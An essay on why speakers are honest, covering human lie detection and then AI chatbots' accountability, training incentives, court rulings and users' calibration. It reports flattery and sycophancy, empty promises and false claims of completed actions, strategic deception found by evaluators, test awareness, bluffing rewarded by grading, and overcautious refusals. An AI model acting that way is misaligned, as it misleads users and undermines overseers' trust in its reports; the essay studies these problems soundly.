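Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If so, the rarity of lies doesn't count against vigilance. Similarly, ticket inspectors may catch few passengers without tickets, but many more people might travel free without them.

But inspection only works if the inspector can recognise a missing ticket, and listeners can rarely recognise a lie by watching the speaker. Suppose the car buyer judges dealers as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's participants did, and buys whenever she believes what she hears. A dealer who says a bad car is good still makes the sale 53% of the time and earns $530 on average, whereas he earns nothing by telling the truth. Her suspicion during the conversation removes less than half of what he would gain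 by lying to someone who believed everything.

The dealer has more to fear from what she learns three weeks later, when the gearbox starts to slip. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or from someone else. He calls this "a normal sensitivity to evidence" rather than vigilance in the relevant sense, because he is asking whether people can catch lies as they hear them.

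Much of the dispute depends on that remark. If vigilance means spotting lies in real time, Michaelian is right that it contributes little. But Sperber and his colleagues seem to define it more broadly. The buyer needs no vigilance to notice that the gearbox slips, but she is checking the source when she connects the fault with what the dealer said and refuses to believe him next time. Without that check, he would lose nothing when she found out, and the deterrence condition would never hold.

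So what Michaelian calls the social cost of lying is largely what Sperber calls vigilance. Sperber's term is more helpful because it draws attention to what listeners have to do for a lie to hurt the liar.

They still disagree about some facts, including how often lies come to light. In 2012 Michaelian thought this seldom happened. Many lies leave no evidence, people sometimes prefer not to find out, and a listener who learns that a source was dishonest may go on believing what the source said. But a year later his explanation of honesty relied partly on lies often coming to light. Later discovery can't be both too rare to protect listeners and common enough to deter speakers, unless speakers greatly overestimate the risk.

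### Judging motives instead of manner

Lie-detection experiments mostly remove the information that a wary listener would want. The judges don't know the speaker, have no stake in the answer, and usually can't tell what the speaker would gain by lying. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge and speaker already knew each other. Sperber and his colleagues therefore argued in 2010 that studying how people adjust their trust to the speaker, topic and situation was more urgent than further work on lie detection.

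Michaelian partly answers this by citing work on close relationships that contradicts the idea that people detect lies much better in someone they know. Shieber adds a review that found lies were about equally detectable regardless of the setting or how motivated the speaker was.

But people detect lies much better when they know about the speaker's motives. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted whether speakers would lie. Judges who saw the speakers' behaviour and also knew about the incentive could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. A further experiment confirmed that the behaviour hadn't given the speakers away.

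This result doesn't show how well listeners usually learn from motives, because Bond and colleagues designed the experiment so that the incentive separated liars from honest speakers. On a car lot every dealer wants the sale, so motives are poor evidence about which of two equally eager dealers to believe. Motives in everyday life probably fall somewhere between these cases. They are good evidence, for instance, about a friend who gets a commission.

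Poor performance at reading faces and voices therefore can't show that vigilance as a whole is ineffective, and that inference was the weakest step in Michaelian's argument.

### Honesty when nobody is watching

In *Watching the watchmen*, Ordóñez Pinilla and Jiménez Leal (2023) criticise explanations of honesty that rely on monitoring, whether by other people, who might punish a liar, or by speakers themselves, who avoid lies that would spoil their self-image. They argue that both explanations fall short, for conceptual and empirical reasons, because they neglect "epistemic privilege", their term for the kind of access a person has when rolling a die in private, where nobody else can see the result.

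The critics have a point about external monitoring, since many people honestly reported die rolls that nobody could check. But their criticism weakens Sperber's view less if, as *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* proposes, vigilance explains where honesty came from rather than what honest people are thinking about. People may then tell the truth without thinking about being caught, just as they enjoy sugar without thinking about calories.

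If this proposal is correct, Reid and Michaelian would be right that many speakers are honest by inclination, and Sperber would be right about why they have it. The proposal is hard to refute because it is consistent with honesty both with and without an audience.

Shieber agrees that people are vigilant but thinks they watch for social status more than for truth. People who meet for the first time exchange pleasantries instead of the most important things they know, and they are often keener to talk than to listen. They also judge competence by appearance. In one study he cites, adults and even children predicted the winners of real elections with more than 70% accuracy after seeing only photographs of the candidates.

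Shieber may well be right that people watch for status in small talk, but they can also watch for lies, as when they ask a car dealer about a gearbox. His argument also relies on the poor results from lie-detection experiments to show that vigilance can't be for finding the truth, and the experiments on motives undermine that.

### Long frauds

If people trust by default, a patient liar should be able to deceive them for a long time. Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment business in New York, reported steady profits for many years while paying withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned American regulators about him from 2000, but the fraud lasted until December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had during the financial crisis. Their statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which didn't exist.

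Madoff's clients had seemingly excellent evidence of his honesty, because each withdrawal he paid was another promise kept. Checking the source therefore made them trust him more. Markopolos instead checked the content of Madoff's claims and concluded that nobody could earn such smooth returns honestly. He warned regulators, but they did not act effectively. The clients' trust supports truth-default theory, but the case also shows that someone with the right knowledge could detect the lie years before the fraud collapsed.

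Science depends on similar trust. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel made up data for years before three junior researchers reported him in 2011, and investigators found fraud in 55 of his publications. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that scientific colleagues have little choice but to trust each other. No scientist could check more than a tiny fraction of the work they rely on, even if they did nothing else.

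Levy discusses two other deceptions. In 2017 and 2018, three authors sent hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, to show that the journals would publish nonsense if it had the right politics. The hoax ended when reporters and one of the journals tried to confirm an author's identity. By then, seven of the 20 papers had succeeded and six had failed.

The other case involved @sciencing_bi, a Twitter account supposedly belonging to an anonymous anthropology professor. In July 2020 the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that the professor had died of COVID-19. She soon admitted that she had invented the professor. Afterwards, people who had been fooled remembered warning signs, such as stock photographs and requests for donations through McLaughlin's payment account.

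Levy thinks these people had behaved reasonably, because the signs were about as likely if the professor was real as if she was invented. A real professor might have used stock photographs to protect her anonymity, and McLaughlin had claimed to be in a relationship with her. Even if the signs pointed to a fake more strongly than Levy allows, a rough calculation supports him. Suppose one account in 1,000 is an invention of this kind, and four independent signs are each twice as likely from a fake account as from a real one. Together, the four signs raise the chance that the account is fake from 0.1% to only about 1.6%.

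Levy also doubts that people can become just a little more suspicious. Most behaviour is ambiguous, so someone who starts looking for deceit finds it everywhere, whether a speaker looks away or holds their gaze. Kim and Levine found in 2011 that suspicion helps people catch lies but makes them disbelieve more truths, with no overall gain in accuracy. Levy adds that the extra distrust would most affect members of groups that people already believe too little.

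Levy accepts that people monitor each other without noticing, and he wants them to start checking deliberately when something seems wrong. Otherwise, he relies on networks of people and institutions to filter out deception. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) object to a related argument in his book *Bad Beliefs* and maintain that deferring to authority uncritically is still irrational.

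Levy's advice works for an ordinary reader, but a network can filter out a fraud only if someone in it is suspicious enough to investigate. Madoff's clients could safely be trusting only if people like Markopolos were suspicious and regulators listened to them. A few wary people can protect many others, so the average listener's skill at spotting lies may be a poor measure of how much vigilance contributes to honesty.

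### What would separate the explanations?

A repeated version of the used-car game could test which checks keep speakers honest. All dealers would know in advance what their buyers could find out. Some buyers would hear only the dealer's claim, some could inspect the car before deciding, and others would learn the truth after the sale and could then avoid that dealer.

If dealers lied less to buyers who could inspect the car, that would suggest that checks during the conversation deter liars, contrary to Michaelian's view. If they lied less only to buyers who learned the truth later, the deterrent would be later discovery, and the two sides would still disagree about whether that counts as vigilance. If they lied little to any of the buyers, that would favour Reid. The die-roll results suggest a mixed outcome, because people exaggerated less when experimenters could check their reports, but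 even when nobody could, they exaggerated much less than they could have.

Researchers could test whether the mental effort of lying deters people by giving some dealers a ready-made lie they could read out. If these dealers lied much more often than those who had to make something up, that would show that the effort is a deterrent.

It would be harder to find out whether honesty lasts once listeners stop enforcing it. A short experiment can't show this, because people arrive with habits they formed elsewhere. Researchers would have to follow people for years after they moved from a village where lies are soon discovered to a city where lies rarely are. If the newcomers slowly became less honest, their honesty had depended on their old neighbours catching lies.

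## Is anyone accountable for what an AI says?

Suppose the used-car dealer puts a chatbot on his website. A buyer asks about the car with the slipping gearbox, and the chatbot replies, "The gearbox is sound." A salesman who told her that would risk his reputation, and she could come back and demand an explanation. The chatbot has no reputation of its own. It runs on a language model that another company built, and it may have no record of her when she comes back.

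Each thing that keeps people honest has a rough counterpart for AI speakers:

| What keeps people honest | Nearest counterpart for an AI speaker |
|---|---|
| Dislike of lying | Training that rewards true answers |
| Reputation | The reputations of the developer and of the firm that uses the model |
| Commitment | Legal responsibility, which falls on those firms |
| Vigilant listeners | Users, graders during training, and outside testers |

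Only training changes the model itself. Reputation and the law put pressure on companies, which may or may not respond by improving the answers.

### What does training reward?

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how the model receives a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and adjusts its internal weights according to how far off it was. After enough repetitions it can continue almost any text plausibly, but the continuation may be false. In March 2023, one of these researchers asked ChatGPT for the date of the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late.

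Many of the people who wrote a model's training text had reputations to protect, so the model benefits indirectly from their honesty. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the model inherits only the text their testimony produced. Nobody in the new conversation takes responsibility for what the model says.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. This is evidence against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones. A model can represent the difference, but whether its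 answers reflect it depends on what the next stage of training rewards.

In that stage the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This favours correct answers when correctness can be checked, for instance by running a computer program to see if it works. When graders can't tell whether an answer is right, they reward answers that seem right.

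The scoring rule also determines when a model should admit ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses points if the grader detects the error, but earns a point if the grader misses it. The table shows how likely a guess must be to be right before it scores better on average than "I don't know".

| Points lost for a detected error | Grader detects every error | Grader detects half of errors |
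|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Guessing always scores better |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |

In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models use the rule in the first row, and so teach models to bluff. OpenAI reported that on one test of factual questions, its o4-mini model answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A later model declined about half of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By correct answers alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

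Training a model on people's approval can also make it more likely to agree with users. Researchers led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

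If training rewards approval, and the user would rather hear something false, the model has something like a conflict of interest, even if it doesn't want anything. This conflict is hard to spot because there is no commission to disclose.

### Does an AI speaker assert anything?

If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, a chatbot's answer may not be an assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that an asserting speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second.

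Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings makes models sensitive to this in a way. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which a bad rating is bad for a system without interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would think the people pressing the button had punished it.

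*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people argue with a chatbot's answers, expect consistency, and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, which they wouldn't do with a thermometer. That is a fair description of how people behave, but it doesn't show that the chatbot owes them anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the relationship as one-sided, since people assess a system's outputs by the rules they apply to each other, while the system makes no commitments. Similarly, *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, which look sincere but can't do what human apologies do.

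The problem is clearer with promises, because a chatbot may promise something it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave five models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In one set-up, the models had no tools and would not run again until the user sent another message, but nobody had told them this. Four small open models promised something they could not do, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their replies. A frontier model from OpenAI did so in 4.4%, though the same model also judged the replies.

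When Tang and colleagues told the small models what they could and couldn't do, these failures fell by nearly half, so the empty promises came partly from missing information. The researchers wrote more than half of the requests themselves, after finding almost none in public chat logs, so the percentages don't show how often this happens to real users.

#### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think the question has no yes-or-no answer. A toddler who replies "zoo!" when someone asks about her day comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. A chatbot can defend an answer, give reasons for it and take it back, and it may have something like partial understanding and beliefs. Its failure to meet all three of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions therefore looks like a matter of degree.

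Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts because they doubt that it makes sense to say someone has promised or asserted something to some degree. The comparison with toddlers seems reasonable for abilities that children acquire gradually, such as understanding, but it is less helpful for responsibility. An adult who crashed after relying on a two-year-old's word that the brakes were safe would blame themselves, not the child.

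#### Someone else's assertion

Another approach is to treat the developer or the firm using the model as the real speaker. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She asks for the flour, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine's words likewise belongs to people or companies, or to nobody.

Williams and Bayne reply that the father knows what he sent his daughter to ask for, whereas nobody at the developer has chosen or approved the particular sentence a chatbot produces. They also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot only passes on someone else's words, it is like a person reading from a script, but this comparison ignores how much the chatbot contributes. If it has freedom to speak for the company, it is like a human spokesperson, who makes assertions about what the company thinks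 and can be blamed for getting them wrong, which brings back the original problem of whether a chatbot can be held accountable.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr adds that a company can be responsible for a product without being responsible for everything the product produces. He imagines a home assistant, still learning its owner's habits, that agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, so dinner is cold. The manufacturer would owe the owner something if the device were defective, but Löhr thinks it owes no apology for one mistake that the manufacturer could neither predict nor control.

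Prediction and control may matter less than Löhr suggests. Employers often have to answer for what their staff tell customers, even when no manager heard the conversation. He is more convincing about the personal side of responsibility. A salesman can tell the buyer why he thought the gearbox was sound, whereas a company may be unable to find out why its model produced the same claim.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a human's. On this account, people can gain knowledge from a chatbot without attributing intentions or responsibility to it, and any blame goes to the people and institutions behind it. But with so many of them involved, the dealer can blame the developer,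 who can blame the data or the dealer's instructions. Freiman acknowledges this "many hands" problem and leaves it for later work.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the exchange as make-believe in which users pretend that the chatbot is a speaker. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot no different in kind from a calculator. The account also offers little help to a buyer who has spent $6,000 relying on the chatbot's answer. Marsili argues that AI outputs satisfy some conceptions of assertion better than others, which seems the most sensible answer to whether they count as assertions. But it leaves open who should bear the loss when the answer is false.

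### Can a company's reputation replace a speaker's?

Testers don't need to catch a particular falsehood if they can measure how often falsehoods occur, much as a parent bird counts how often its chick begs. They can put the same question to a model a thousand times, which they could not do with a car dealer. Tang and colleagues collected 23,440 replies from the four small models alone. A developer whose models often mislead people should find it hard to hide the pattern, at least on questions that testers think to ask and can answer themselves.

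Exposure hurts the developer only if customers leave. Sperber's objection about the unreliable sister applies here too, because people won't give up a useful source over a few errors, especially if its rivals make similar ones. Some may prefer the source that flatters them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of a public outcry, so it clearly cared about its reputation. But it had released the update partly because users in its trials seemed to like it, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

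People also attach reputations to product names, but the models behind those names change every few months. If a developer replaces a model and keeps the name, users may be relying on the old model's good record when they trust the new one.

#### Published rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, lists honesty and transparency among five guiding values. Such a document works something like a commitment, because a user who catches a model misleading people can point to it, and OpenAI can't easily deny that it meant its models to be honest.

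A developer can publish a rule with little effort, though, and can also rewrite it. The rule also describes what the developer is aiming for, not what its training has achieved. It deters false answers only if somebody tests the model against it and the developer loses something when the model fails.

#### Outside evaluators

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice when it released the final model, and said the problem had been largely fixed. This check happened before any user could be misled, whereas a car buyer usually discovers a dealer's lie after paying.

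But the evaluators depended on Anthropic for early access, and Anthropic was free to ignore their advice. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it.

Rather than look for a speaker to blame, two proposals try to make blame less necessary by making individual answers easier to check. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, suggest that trust should depend on properties that others can verify, including competence and openness to being proved wrong, and that technical records should show where information came from. The researchers work at Google, which has an interest in the outcome, but their proposal doesn't require trusting Google. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) goes further and would let a system make an unhedged claim only when it can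 supply a warrant that people can challenge.

### What have courts decided?

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the ordinary price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

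In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it gives little support to a car dealer who wants to blame his chatbot.

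General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because their users have usually seen a warning that answers may be wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of such warnings and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A mechanic who hedges with "I think" marks one claim as less certain than the others, but a warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt.

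A Munich court took a stricter view in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, because none of the linked pages tied the publishers to scams. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves.

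The Munich court held Google responsible for the summary, though it said that the summary didn't express anyone's conviction and that an AI's opinion is the result of an algorithm. This is close to the commitment view of assertion, since Google was responsible whether or not anyone there believed the claim or even knew about it.

Google plans to appeal. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the ruling, if it stands, could affect every AI service that answers questions. Techdirt adds that no developer can guarantee correct answers, so some might withdraw their chatbots from countries whose courts follow the Munich ruling. A milder response would be to make models refuse more questions. Tang and colleagues found a similar side effect when they gave models strict instructions about promises, as the models began to refuse even things they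 could do.

American law on this question remains unsettled. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over claims that its former chatbot, Bard, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the case proceed in July under ordinary defamation rules, leaving the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge wouldn't rule out at this early stage that an AI tool can review its own programming. But a chatbot's agreement with a suspicious user is weak evidence that the suspicion is correct, because training can reward agreement.

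The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money someone loses simply by acting on bad information. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers all objected to what an AI had told other people about them. Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, who has a strong motive to discover it and sue. It does much less for the user who believed the statement. Moffatt was such a user, but he also had a contract with the company whose chatbot misled him.

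### Who has something to lose?

The deterrence condition compares the gain from a lie with the chance of exposure times the loss if exposed. It also applies to carelessness if the gain is the money a company saves by not checking its chatbot's answers. The result differs for the firm using the chatbot, the developer and the model.

A firm is likely to be found out when its AI gives a false answer about the firm's own products. Moffatt found out as soon as Air Canada refused his refund. But the airline lost little. It had kept C$650.88 that Moffatt should have saved, and the tribunal made it pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. On those figures alone, a company would save money by refusing such refunds unless at least 80% of misled customers sued and won, and few people go to a tribunal over C$650. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award did, but such cases will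 attract less attention once there have been many of them.

A chatbot can also make a firm's reputation easier to defend. Suppose the car buyer's complaints would cost the dealer four visits from other customers, worth $2,000 in total. With the earlier odds of 90% that she discovers the fault and 70% that she then tells people, his expected loss is $1,260, which is more than the $1,000 he makes on the sale. If half of the customers he would have lost accept the excuse that the chatbot got it wrong, his expected loss falls to $630, so he gains by leaving the faulty chatbot on without having to lie himself.

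The developer is unlikely to lose anything over one wrong answer to one user. The user may never discover the error, or may have no loss to claim for. The expected loss is larger when the answer defames someone who can afford a lawyer, or when a business customer measures the error rate and can switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to prevent errors that testers count or people might sue over than to prevent a plausible mistake about medieval history.

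A deployed model has nothing at stake in a conversation. The nearest thing to a penalty comes during training, when the model's chance of being caught is the share of errors that graders detect. With a penalty of three points, bluffing lowers the model's expected score only if graders detect more than a quarter of the errors. Detecting them is easy in arithmetic and much harder in a long answer about a subject the graders don't know.

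Graders also miss most of what people discover later, and those discoveries are what a lying dealer has most to fear. A slipping gearbox can affect the chatbot's future answers only if the buyer reports it and the developer uses her report in training. If she rated the chatbot's answer at all, she probably did so on the day she read it, three weeks before the gearbox began to slip.

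## Do people judge AI speakers accurately?

Suppose the car buyer describes a whining noise in second gear to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether it is serious. Within seconds she gets a clear, friendly, four-paragraph answer, and nobody seems to gain if she believes it. If a mechanic had written it for her, she would have good reason to trust it.

Calibration is how closely a listener's trust in a source matches its reliability. If the buyer gives a chatbot's answers an 80% chance of being right, and about 80% of them are, she is well calibrated. She can go wrong by trusting too much or too little. She also needs to tell good answers from bad ones, because if she gives every answer an 80% chance, she is right on average but can't tell which ones to doubt.

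### When a cue stops meaning anything

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that the fluency, warmth and apparent disinterest of AI systems are "honest non-signals", meaning that the systems aren't faking them, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. A mechanic who can explain gearboxes fluently has usually thought about them, whereas a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. Warmth takes a person time and attention, but a chatbot can be warm to everyone at once. A person with no commission to earn has less reason to lie, while a model's lack of a commission shows only that it has no interests at all.

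People have learned to discount advertising slogans, but Maynard thinks a chatbot's manner is harder to discount. Everyone knows that a slogan takes no effort and that the advertiser wants a sale, whereas four paragraphs from a chatbot about a user's own gearbox look like work done as a favour.

Bayes' rule shows how much a misread cue matters. Suppose half of the people who might advise the buyer are competent, and 80% of the competent ones explain themselves fluently, compared with 20% of the others. Competent advisers are then four times as likely to be fluent, so fluency should raise her trust from 50% to 80% (80 ÷ (80 + 20)). Now suppose half of a chatbot's answers about gearboxes are competent, and 99% of both the competent and the incompetent answers are fluent. Fluency should then leave her trust at 50%. If she reads it as she would in a person, she will be 80% sure of answers that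 are right half the time. In the used-car game, she would expect to gain $800 by buying on that advice but would lose $1,000 on average.

Misreading fluency does less harm when more of the chatbot's answers are competent. If 95% are, the same mistake raises her trust only to 98.7%. But she would then expect one bad answer in 77 when the real rate is one in 20, which could matter if she is deciding whether to have her brakes checked.

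Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that people's checks still work but the cues they rely on have lost what made them reliable. This is a response to Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. Confidence is a useful cue among people because they risk their reputations by expressing it, but a model trained to please its users can sound just as confident without risking anything.

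In one of Kubsch's examples, a student asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. If the answer is that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will object. But the answer might be that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy. This is also wrong, because gravity returns that energy as the ball falls. A student who can't tell whether the claim is right may accept it because it sounds like physics.

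Both accounts are arguments rather than experimental findings, and Maynard says nobody has directly tested his. He expects people to be less affected when they know the subject, have a lot at stake or keep seeing the system fail. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice errors. He concedes, though, that experience could equally make them better judges.

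### Treating a chatbot like any other source

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through five ways in which people assess claims they find online, and finds a problem with each.

| Method | Problem with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the source is an authority | It has no concern for whether its answers are true |
| See whether it writes like an expert | It writes like an expert whether or not it is right |
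| Ask whether the claim is plausible | This rules out absurd answers, but nothing marks a guess as a guess |
| Test it on something you already know | It can be right about one topic and wrong about the next |
| Compare several sources | Asking more chatbots adds little, and other sources take time |

Magnus tried ChatGPT on an obscure idea in the philosophy of science called the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. When he asked about it directly, the chatbot said it had no information. When he first asked about a related and better-known argument, it answered well, then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had tested it on the familiar argument would have been misled about the unfamiliar one. This test works better with a human expert, because it would be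 a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the listener's does.

These examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and part of the argument is outdated. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only what people write, not the world they write about. That is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's finding that models contain patterns that track whether a statement is true. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, which makes comparing sources quicker. But his point about testing still applies to any system whose abilities are uneven in ways its users can't predict.

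### What the model knows and what people think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell when a language model is right. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, which users normally don't see. The researchers compared the model's confidence with the estimates of people who saw only its answer and explanation. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

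The judgements are scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, but people who had read the standard explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked too trusting. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the results might differ with newer models.

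Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at judging a model's answers. They also did no better than the model when they rejected its answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Assistants that agree

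People sometimes prefer a kind adviser to a competent one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with AI. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to agree mildly, one told to agree strongly, and one that kept its usual behaviour. All four scored 53% or 54% on a test of general knowledge. In another test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right on 82% of the questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most agreeable one.

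Two hundred people then each talked with one of these versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary version 4.26. People trusted the agreeable versions no more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already so agreeable.

People therefore gave less trust to the version that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. But they couldn't see this resistance, and a question about the four-day week has no agreed right answer that could reveal the other versions' errors. They may have disliked that version's tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so they can't say which one lowered the ratings.

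An AI's agreement does more obvious damage when people consult it about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to endorse their actions or didn't. Those who got the agreeable model were surer afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more. Naveed and Fain also describe a study by Rathje and colleagues, in which political conversations with an agreeable AI made people's views more extreme and more certain.

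An AI's verdict on a quarrel is informative only if it could have gone the other way. Naveed and Fain gave each version of their model 1,591 conflicts, described once from each side. The ordinary version cleared both people of blame in 25% of the conflicts, and the most agreeable version did so in 63%. But each person sees only their own conversation with the AI, so neither would discover that it had also cleared the other.

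### Recognising and labelling AI text

Listeners can't adjust for an AI speaker unless they know they are dealing with one. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a self-description of the kind people post on dating, job and lodging sites. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. Many took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. The researchers showed that an AI could use these cues to write self-descriptions that were judged human more often than those written by people.

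Experience seems to help people recognise AI writing, though it does little to help them detect lies. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used AI for their own writing judged whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

If AI text were labelled, readers wouldn't need to recognize it themselves, but a label doesn't show whether the text is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, with some labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. In a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public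 policy. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the arguments were or how much they changed their minds.

These studies suggest that an AI label makes some people slightly more doubtful about some kinds of text. The label can improve their calibration only if they already know how reliable AI is on the subject.

### Trusting AI too little

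Some people may turn to AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI chatbot 28%, mostly for factual matters such as history and recipes. Those who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

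This is weak evidence. The researchers used the students' backgrounds and levels of trust to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations. Their predictions scored between 54% and 63% on the same scale as before, where guessing scores 50%. They did better at identifying the students who favoured AI overall, scoring 74%. But a student may look up a date with a chatbot instead of asking a priest without having anything against priests.

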